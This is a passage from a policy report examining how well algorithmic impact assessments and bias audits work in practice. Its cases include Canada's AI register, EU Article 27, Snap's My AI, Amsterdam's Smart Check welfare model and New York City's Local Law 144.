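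The register is probably also incomplete. It includes only 42 institutions, while Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled this first version from existing records, including published impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in parliament. A system that appeared in none of those records could easily be missing. But some published assessments may concern rule-based systems that do not belong in an AI register.

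A real compliance rate would be the share of systems in use and covered by the directive that have a published assessment. The register fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's purpose, status, developer and data, but not whether the directive applies to it or whether the department has completed an assessment. With those two fields, anyone could calculate the rate. The government has an opportunity to add them. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records a public consultation on improving the register from January to March 2026, with a report on the responses due in the autumn.

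Das and colleagues criticise the register more broadly for offering "visibility without contestability". Many entries describe a system's speed or convenience without mentioning that it can make mistakes, and few explain how staff learn to recognise them. A person refused a benefit would learn from such an entry that a system existed, but not what to challenge. Das and colleagues studied the entries rather than the departments' daily work, so staff may receive training that is not mentioned in the register, but the public cannot check this from the entries.

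Official reviews of the directive also point to problems with compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document that does not represent the government's official view, listed peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. One goal of the fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a report before each system went into use, confirming that it met the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an annual summary of these reports. This suggests the Secretariat had no routine way to verify compliance during the directive's first five years.

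The government announced in June 2025 that it had made senior officials more accountable and strengthened the requirements for testing and monitoring. Its current guidance refers to two reporting requirements where the earlier directive had one, so some version of the signed report has probably taken effect. Before the amendments, the Treasury Board could respond to a missing assessment with any measure it considered appropriate and that Canada's Financial Administration Act allowed, so officials had little idea what the penalty would be.

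### Whether an assessment changes a system

Departments have to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into use. Comparing the two versions could show, for example, that a benefit tool first designed to refuse claims by itself now sends doubtful claims to an officer.

But departments only have to publish the final version of an assessment. A department that abandons a project because the first assessment went badly does not have to publish anything. The cases that would best support the directive are therefore the hardest for outsiders to find. Even with both the first and final versions, it could be difficult to tell whether the assessment caused a change or whether lawyers or budget staff had already asked for it.

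Judged against the four levels of evidence, a published assessment shows that a department has adopted the control and met the duty to publish, but not whether it meets its other duties or whether the system would have been worse without the assessment. The 2024 draft would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides, and to act on what they found. These records would be more useful for measuring harm. For example, if officers overrode the tool on half of the claims from people with several jobs, the department would know that the tool was failing that group.

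### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system, but the Act has no equivalent of Canada's score. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover systems that help run critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Using AI to decide who is eligible for public benefits counts as high-risk, so a town council in the EU would probably have to assess the screening tool.

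The council would describe how it planned to use the tool, for how long and how often. It would identify the groups of people the tool might affect and the specific harms they could suffer, drawing on information from the provider. It would also explain how people would oversee the tool and what the council would do if harm occurred, including how claimants could complain. It could rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, but would have to update it if the facts changed.

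The council would send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems, using a standard form. Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval or to have an outside expert check its answers. In Canada, a system with a very high score cannot start without the Treasury Board's approval. But the EU duty is part of a statute, and it applies to some private companies as well as public bodies.

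European law already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to handle personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The newer assessment also covers other rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The deployer does not have to repeat work that the data protection assessment already covers.

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but changes to the Act's timetable that year postponed it to 2 December 2027, so its effects cannot be assessed yet. Dutch pilots of a similar assessment, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, have already revealed some practical problems. The report on the pilots, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024), recommended exploring whether and how to align that assessment with Article 27, and clarifying how it relates to the many other assessments an organisation may have to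 complete.

It also recommended better coordination between public bodies, especially when municipalities use the same algorithm. This could save a small council a lot of work. However, if one council uses the algorithm's scores to choose which claims to check and another uses them to refuse claims, they can share a description of the model, but each needs its own account of the harm.

### The UK inquiry into Snap's chatbot

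Britain kept the duty to write data protection impact assessments when it left the EU. Before using people's data, an organisation must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate an assessment it considers inadequate and, if necessary, order the organisation to stop using the data.

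Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, introduced a chatbot called My AI to paying British subscribers in February 2023 and to its other British users that April. The chatbot used technology from OpenAI. Snapchat had about 21 million monthly users in Britain, including children aged 13 to 17.

Snap had assessed the risks of My AI before launching it. In October 2023 the regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice, provisionally finding that the assessment was inadequate, particularly on the risks to children. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI from British users until it had completed a proper assessment.

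Snap then reviewed the risks more thoroughly and produced a new assessment. In May 2024 the regulator closed the inquiry without a final notice, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law. Snap probably acted partly because it risked losing the product in a large market. That threat was much more specific than anything in Canada's directive, and the regulator did not need to understand OpenAI's model to make it.

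Much less is known about what changed in the chatbot. The regulator said Snap had shown that it had put appropriate safeguards in place, but did not list them or identify which were new in its announcement. Snap had announced some protections in spring 2023, before the notice, such as having My AI take a user's age into account. My AI stayed available in Britain throughout the inquiry. To test whether children were safer, asking the chatbot the same questions from a 13-year-old's account before and after the inquiry would have been better than comparing the two assessments.

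## What impact assessments changed at a streaming company and in two cities

Snap rewrote its assessment under the threat of losing a product in Britain. Most organisations that assess an AI system face no such threat, and outsiders seldom learn whether the assessment changed anything. More is known about an audio-streaming company and the cities of San José and Amsterdam, because researchers or journalists observed their work closely.

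### Reasons to distrust a self-assessment

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Andrew Selbst considered what would happen if a law made private companies assess their own algorithms. The law would aim to make the people who build a system think about its social effects early, when changes are easy to make, and to leave a record of their decisions that regulators and lawmakers can learn from.

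Only the company's own staff know enough to do the assessment, so in practice the company decides which harms to look for and how to describe them. Selbst expected companies to use that freedom to avoid liability and protect profits, which would make the first aim hard to achieve in the short term. For example, an engineer who writes that a system probably underpays one group of workers has created evidence for a future lawsuit, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

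At the extreme, the result is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation takes visible steps to follow a rule, such as forming committees and writing reports, without changing what it does. The council in the invented example might write a truthful assessment after it had already decided to buy the screening tool. Because symbolic and genuine compliance can produce the same paperwork, the best evidence of genuine compliance is a decision that would otherwise have gone differently.

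Even a sincere assessment can miss the harms people suffer. Metcalf and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argued that the "impacts" in an assessment are things the assessors have chosen to measure, which stand in for those harms. The council might measure the average delay in days, while the harm to one claimant is an eviction notice. If the average is a poor substitute for that harm, the council can improve it without helping the claimant. Canada's scoring system is open to the same objection.

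### 107 assessments at an audio-streaming company

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments that employees of a large audio-streaming platform had written about their own systems. Some of these systems used AI and others followed simpler rules. The researchers also drew on interviews with eight engineers, product leaders and staff who helped teams with the process. The study does not name the platform, which funded the research, but three of the five authors list current or past jobs at Spotify.

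In 2021 the company set central requirements for teams that build algorithmic systems. It trained the teams and assigned each a representative, who reviewed the team's impact assessment and turned the problems it raised into a work plan. The assessment form had more than two dozen questions, including whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or creators and, if not, when it planned to. Other questions covered a realistic worst case, the threshold at which the team would correct an unequal outcome, any changes it had already made, and what it would want from an outside auditor.

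These questions are good because a team that has done no testing has to admit it. But the process did not include a full technical audit of each model's code or outputs, and Ashar and colleagues list as a limitation the lack of direct contact with people who may have been harmed.

Employees named specific harms. One system made compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks. Rankings that favoured popular creators could keep new ones from being heard and earning money. Listeners in new markets might get worse recommendations because the company had less data about them, and searches in languages other than English might work less well. A fraud detection system could wrongly end a paying customer's subscription, which was probably the most serious harm to an individual.

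An outsider with a general checklist would probably have missed the minimum number of tracks. On this evidence, asking the people who build a system brings out problems, as Selbst's first aim requires, but it does not show what they chose to leave out.

Ashar and colleagues credit the process with formal programmes of work that improved recommendations and search, and with better data for tracking the platform's effects. They say it also helped teams use only the data they needed and add safeguards against unintentionally amplifying content, and that it informed the company's work on dangerous, deceptive and sensitive material.

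The study gives no figures for the five changes, such as how many of the 107 systems changed. In their assessments, teams mixed remedies they had completed with ones they planned. The company had good commercial reasons to improve its search and recommendations anyway, and the study does not describe any of the changes as losing it revenue or listeners. This pattern fits Selbst's prediction, though a better test would be a change that helped little-known artists but reduced the time people spent listening. There is no sign that anyone suppressed an awkward finding, but a study by insiders would be unlikely to report it if they had.

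### What got in the way of the streaming teams

Many teams did not know how to judge what they found. Suppose listeners in a new market skip 30% of recommended songs, and listeners elsewhere skip 20%. The gap might come from a fault in the model or from a catalogue with less music that the new listeners like. The form called for a threshold, but the teams had no agreed measures of harm, baselines for comparison or limits at which to act. They asked the company to supply these.

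Reorganisations had also left teams in charge of old systems they had not built and did not fully understand. Some teams depended on data from another team's system but could not persuade that team to fix a problem in it. Neither difficulty has much to do with a model's scale. Even a set of simple rules can be opaque to its owners if everyone who wrote it has left.

Teams were also short of time. They often lacked the engineers to run the recommended tests, and they put other commitments ahead of problems they had identified themselves until the company made such work a priority. Interviews suggested that telling staff to do assessments because it was "the right thing to do" did not always motivate them. Ashar and colleagues recommend recognising the work and including it in performance reviews.

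The study had no comparison group of similar systems that nobody assessed, and trade secrets make it hard for outsiders to repeat. The company could have learned more by assessing half of its systems a year before the rest and counting the changes in each half. The study is good evidence that the company adopted assessments and that many teams completed them. The only evidence that systems changed is the study's own account, and nobody measured whether artists or listeners were better off.

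### San José and the vehicles people live in

In July 2023 San José's city council told staff to find out whether cameras and AI could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. That December the city began driving a vehicle with cameras through one district. Software companies used the images to train models to recognise objects including potholes, illegally dumped rubbish and obstructions in bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

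The city's digital privacy office expected objections, so it was already working on an impact assessment with a lab at the research institute Data & Society. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by two members of the institute (Young and Kneese, 2025), describes the process. Many residents contributed to the assessment, mainly people working for immigrant rights, while the city itself contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Many residents feared that the city would use the system to penalise people living in vehicles, not to help them find housing. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents, a concern that could not be addressed by changing the software.

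The assessment was still under way in 2024 when The Guardian reported the pilot on its front page. The public reaction was fierce, and one campaign group called the pilot dystopian. City staff said they would reassess it. According to Young and Kneese, the city then shifted its focus from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety. By August, *San José applies AI to improve street safety* (Andrews, 2024) described the extended project as an attempt to improve traffic safety.

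Young and Kneese give the newspaper most of the credit for this, even though their own lab ran the assessment. The article raised many of the same concerns as the residents, but it made them public and got a response from the city, so it probably determined when the city acted. The assessment also influenced what the city did next, because residents had named road safety as a priority during it and city staff had already heard the objections in detail.

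Technical failure may also have played a part. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's own status report, attributes the removal of encampment detection to "capacity limitations and privacy concerns". The models identified potholes with 97% accuracy but lived-in vehicles with only 12.5%, so the city would have lost little by no longer trying to detect lived-in vehicles.

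It is also unclear whether the city completely stopped using the AI to detect lived-in vehicles. In September 2025, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed them among the things the AI was trained to spot. The press release may have repeated an old description of the pilot, but it weakens the claim that public pressure ended this use.

The City of San José's separate *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* prohibits using the images to identify individuals, investigate immigration status or monitor people engaged in legal activity. The city must delete the data or blur faces and number plates within a month. However, police may ask for stored footage, and the permitted uses include finding parking violations and abandoned vehicles. Someone sleeping in a van that has stood in one place for four days could therefore still attract the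 city's attention, even if no model labelled the van as lived-in. In the pilot, another technical failure limited this risk, because the model lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly.

Young and Kneese conclude that assessments rarely contain anything that forces an organisation to act on them. They recommend reporting directly to senior decision-makers, publishing early findings and building alliances with journalists. City staff told them that an assessment conducted in public, or published sooner, could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. But working with journalists could lose assessors the organisation's cooperation, which they usually need to see the system at all. Selbst saw the same dependence in companies.

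Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) turns the lab's experience into a procedure for other public bodies. Staff hold two sessions of up to 90 minutes with each affected group, one to explain AI and one to discuss the proposed system, ideally before the city has chosen a product. The toolkit recommends publishing the final report. It acknowledges that the process "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system". The sessions can reveal fears that nobody thought to measure, but they cannot show whether the system later harmed anyone.

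### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam did take measurements on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation, much like the council's screening tool. During an investigation, officials may demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and find more genuine errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

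Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its documents. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the journalists had to trust the city's figures. It reports no sign that anyone had altered them, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

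The city reviewed Smart Check thoroughly. The project's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, among others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

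City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's objections, staff used fewer variables in the model and dropped some that might cause bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council still called on the city to stop the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued with the experiment.

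### The bias before and during the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year's worth of applications. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases to find out which flags were wrong, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
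| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam had chosen the measure in the second row as its standard of fairness because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. By that standard, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, wrongly flagging them about 30% more often. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so the model treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the third row. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot meet all of these standards at once, so the city's choice, though reasonable, was as much political as technical.

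The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, data scientists changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more to cases in which a Western applicant had. They did the reverse for cases that had needed no investigation. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and the city's internal results showed a 20% improvement in accuracy.

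In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a pilot with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had never tested for, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap.

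Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women, a gap that chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the figures would be about 240 and 293, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. He said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which is a more cautious claim than saying that it was.

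The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers kept screening applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article states that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could judge the pilot only against caseworkers' earlier results on different applications.

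### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

The city stopped the project after a pilot in which it measured how the model handled real applications. It had set two tests for the pilot, whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers. None of the written reviews had stopped the project. The decision-maker also answered to an elected council, and journalists had been asking for the project's documents since January. Any one of these might have been enough to stop the project, but together they produced an unusually clear case of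 a control changing a decision.

It is less certain whether the decision reduced harm. It probably spared some people a needless investigation, because the model had been flagging more applicants without finding errors any more reliably. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to them was also a choice. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

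Official documents gave little sign of Smart Check's problems. Seven weeks before the project ended, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply to its audit office, welcomed the finding that the city's framework for algorithms dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks. That finding was about the framework in general, and the reply does not name the three algorithms the auditors examined. The executive accepted their advice to decide questions of fairness itself and agreed that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at choosing whom to investigate. The pilot had contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first.

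### What a readable model did not solve

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of transparent model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information about an applicant. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged anyone whose score exceeded 0.56. City staff could see how each one had affected a given score, but they did not foresee the reversal of the bias, and Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain it afterwards.

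The trouble probably came from the training data and the city's choice of threshold rather than the model's arithmetic. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the mistakes and prejudices of the people who had chosen and judged those cases. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch led the city to set the threshold too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people but not the change in who was wrongly flagged.

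Leaving out gender and nationality did not prevent bias either, because other information can be statistically linked to both. An engineer can read the model to see how it uses an applicant's assets, but finding out whether it treats women worse than men requires checking the flagged applications and counting the mistakes, just as it would with an opaque model. Even the repair resembled those used on large language models. The data scientists changed the training data and retrained the model rather than finding and correcting a faulty rule, and this caused side effects they had not tested for.

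The model's readability still helped. The Participation Council could object to particular variables, and journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them. An applicant could, in principle, learn which facts had raised their score. With a large opaque model, the council would have had much less to argue about, and an applicant might have received only a plausible-sounding explanation.

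Opacity therefore seems to matter more for explaining a decision to one person than for detecting unfairness to a group. Amsterdam never built an opaque version of Smart Check, so how much worse one would have done is unknown. But the city understood its model unusually well and still needed a pilot, a standard to judge it by and an official willing to end it, which suggests that organisational controls are more than a substitute for understanding the model.

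The standard illustrates Metcalf and colleagues' point. A wrongly flagged application counts once in the city's figures, whether it led to a quick paperwork check or a search of someone's home. A version of Smart Check that spread its mistakes evenly would have passed this fairness test even if every mistake had delayed a family's rent. Likewise, a detector in San José could have reached 97% accuracy on lived-in vehicles and still made residents' fears worse.

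### Selbst's case for requiring assessments anyway

Selbst expected companies to bend impact assessments to their own interests but still thought the law should require them. These assessments, which began in American environmental law, are most useful when a project's effects are uncertain, the people who could estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public cannot get the information any other way. Selbst argued that algorithms meet all three conditions. Regulators can also learn from the records even if many companies comply only in part. Selbst hoped that the habit of documenting decisions would eventually help change the industry's culture and reduce the need for enforcement.

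The streaming study offers some support for the hope of cultural change. Employees asked for more training, clearer limits and outside experts, which suggests they didn't see the form as pure bureaucracy. But their work on the problems they found still depended on managers' priorities.

Selbst's argument about records is the stronger one, and Amsterdam's experience supports it, although Selbst was writing about companies. Officials in other cities can now learn from a failed project in detail, including its biases and costs, because Amsterdam kept good records and released them when journalists asked. The streaming company's 107 assessments may be just as informative, but outsiders have only a summary that the company's own researchers helped write. Hiring private assessors might not help much, since Selbst expected them to depend on the companies for business.

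A law could require companies to file their assessments with a regulator, which could compare hundreds of them to find recurring problems. But employees who know a regulator will read their answers may write more guardedly than the streaming company's staff did, so the law might have to prevent candid answers from being used against the company in court.

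## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats different groups, instead of filing an assessment with a regulator. An employer may use certain software to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has conducted a bias audit of it within the past year. The audit statistically compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. It is much narrower than the impact assessments that governments require elsewhere, since nobody has to describe possible harms or plan how to reduce them.

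The city council passed the law in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction in the world had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that word narrowly, so the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other evidence.

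The law can require an audit at one company but not at another that uses the same program to score CVs. A company that bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work test needs an audit. A company that bases 30% on the score and 40% on the interview doesn't, as long as it never lets the score overrule its other evidence.

The job must be at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, says that employers don't need an audit to search CV databases for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job. The company that made the software has no duties under the law. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software developers based elsewhere.

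### What employers have to do

The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool. Several employers can rely on the same audit, usually only if each has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool.

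The employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, along with the date it started using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but DCWP's rule does not require the employer to provide one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes this as a right to "opt out".

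An employer can owe up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so 30 days of use could lead to penalties of up to $44,000. Missing notices count as further violations. Wright and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about whether to count violations by tool, by job advertisement or by applicant, which could change the total enormously.

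### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members who advance to the next stage, then divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. If 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women advance, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

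American employers often compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal discrimination guidelines. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may disadvantage a group and deserves a closer look. The women's ratio of 0.75 in the example is below this threshold, but it would have reached 0.8 if eight more women had succeeded.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and according to DCWP's guidance, it requires no particular action whatever the audit shows, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. One worked example in DCWP's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", where Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would satisfy Local Law 144 by publishing it. The ratio is based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. If two more had, it would have been 0.56.

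An auditor can calculate all of these ratios from a list of each applicant's sex, race and result, so the control is well suited to an opaque model and the vendor does not have to reveal its trade secrets.

But the ratio does not show why the women did worse. With this many applicants, chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time, but the men may have been better qualified on average, or the tool may have penalised women for career breaks. Amsterdam's test of its welfare model came closer to answering this question, because experts rechecked the flagged cases and counted the mistakes. An auditor in New York only counts who advanced and does not have to check whether the tool picks good employees.

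The audit can also miss disparities when a tool scores applicants, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the share selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of those are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, since employers set their own cut-offs.

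### Who published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices the way a job applicant would. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

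These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because someone looking at an employer's website cannot tell why no audit is posted. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for any jobs. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden an audit whose results it disliked.

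Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether missing documents mean that an employer is breaking the law. They could count the employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law. Asking the employers helped only a little, because 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check.

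The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses, and it covers only the first few months after enforcement began. But later searches did not find many more audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report had estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This software often includes AI, but much of it may fall outside the law.

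### Why silence is the safer choice

An employer decides for itself whether its tool substantially assists a decision, and does not have to tell anyone its conclusion. If it concludes that the law does not apply, it publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that has no tool or ignores the law. DCWP can question that conclusion only if it learns about the tool, and it has mostly waited for complaints.

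Applicants are badly placed to complain. DCWP asks them for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Someone who received no notice will rarely know that a tool scored their application, let alone what it was called.

Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk, because rejected applicants can use a posted ratio of, say, 0.75 in a discrimination claim, and Local Law 144 offers employers no protection from such claims. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily violations would bring a maximum fine of $547,500, and argue that a discrimination case could cost an employer much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a bad audit not to publish it and to accept the small chance of a fine.

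Some evidence suggests that employers do this. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when they asked.

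If unfavorable audits go unpublished, the published ones would make hiring software look less biased than it is. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. These auditors sell bias audits, which may influence their view, but they have also seen unpublished results.

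### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. All of them concerned hiring, and none dealt only with promotion.

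In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the result of nine ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios. An audit with every required breakdown has 23, three of which equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, about 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Many of the groups are also small enough for chance to produce a low ratio. The 53% figure is therefore a reason to look more closely at those tools, but it is weak evidence that half of the audited tools discriminate.

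Missing demographic data makes even the good results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rules require auditors to leave these applicants out of the calculation and state how many there were. DCWP does not allow auditors to use software to guess the missing information.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with missing demographic data could change the impact ratio. Suppose another 200 applicants in the earlier example left the question about sex blank. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. If all were women and all advanced, it would be 320 out of 1,000, or 32%. With the men's rate still at 20%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6.

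Gerchick and colleagues found by this method that 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. The method assumes the worst for each group in turn, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the 200 advanced, which the employer already knows, but the rules do not require this.

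An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a few people can change the ratio greatly. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Leaving them out is statistically sound for a single audit, but pooling several years of data would eventually make these groups large enough to measure.

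The rules let auditors use invented or specially collected "test data" instead of real hiring data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports used it. DCWP has set no standards for test data. One auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which cannot show how the tool treats real people. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

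Audits that used real data could be uninformative too. An employer may rely on an audit that pools figures from many companies, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. If a large company uses a tool fairly and a small one sets a cut-off that excludes most women, the pooled ratio may look fine for both.

Auditors calculate the impact ratio by dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the point of comparison. A standard template would be an easy way to prevent this.

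### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a more detailed account. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement.

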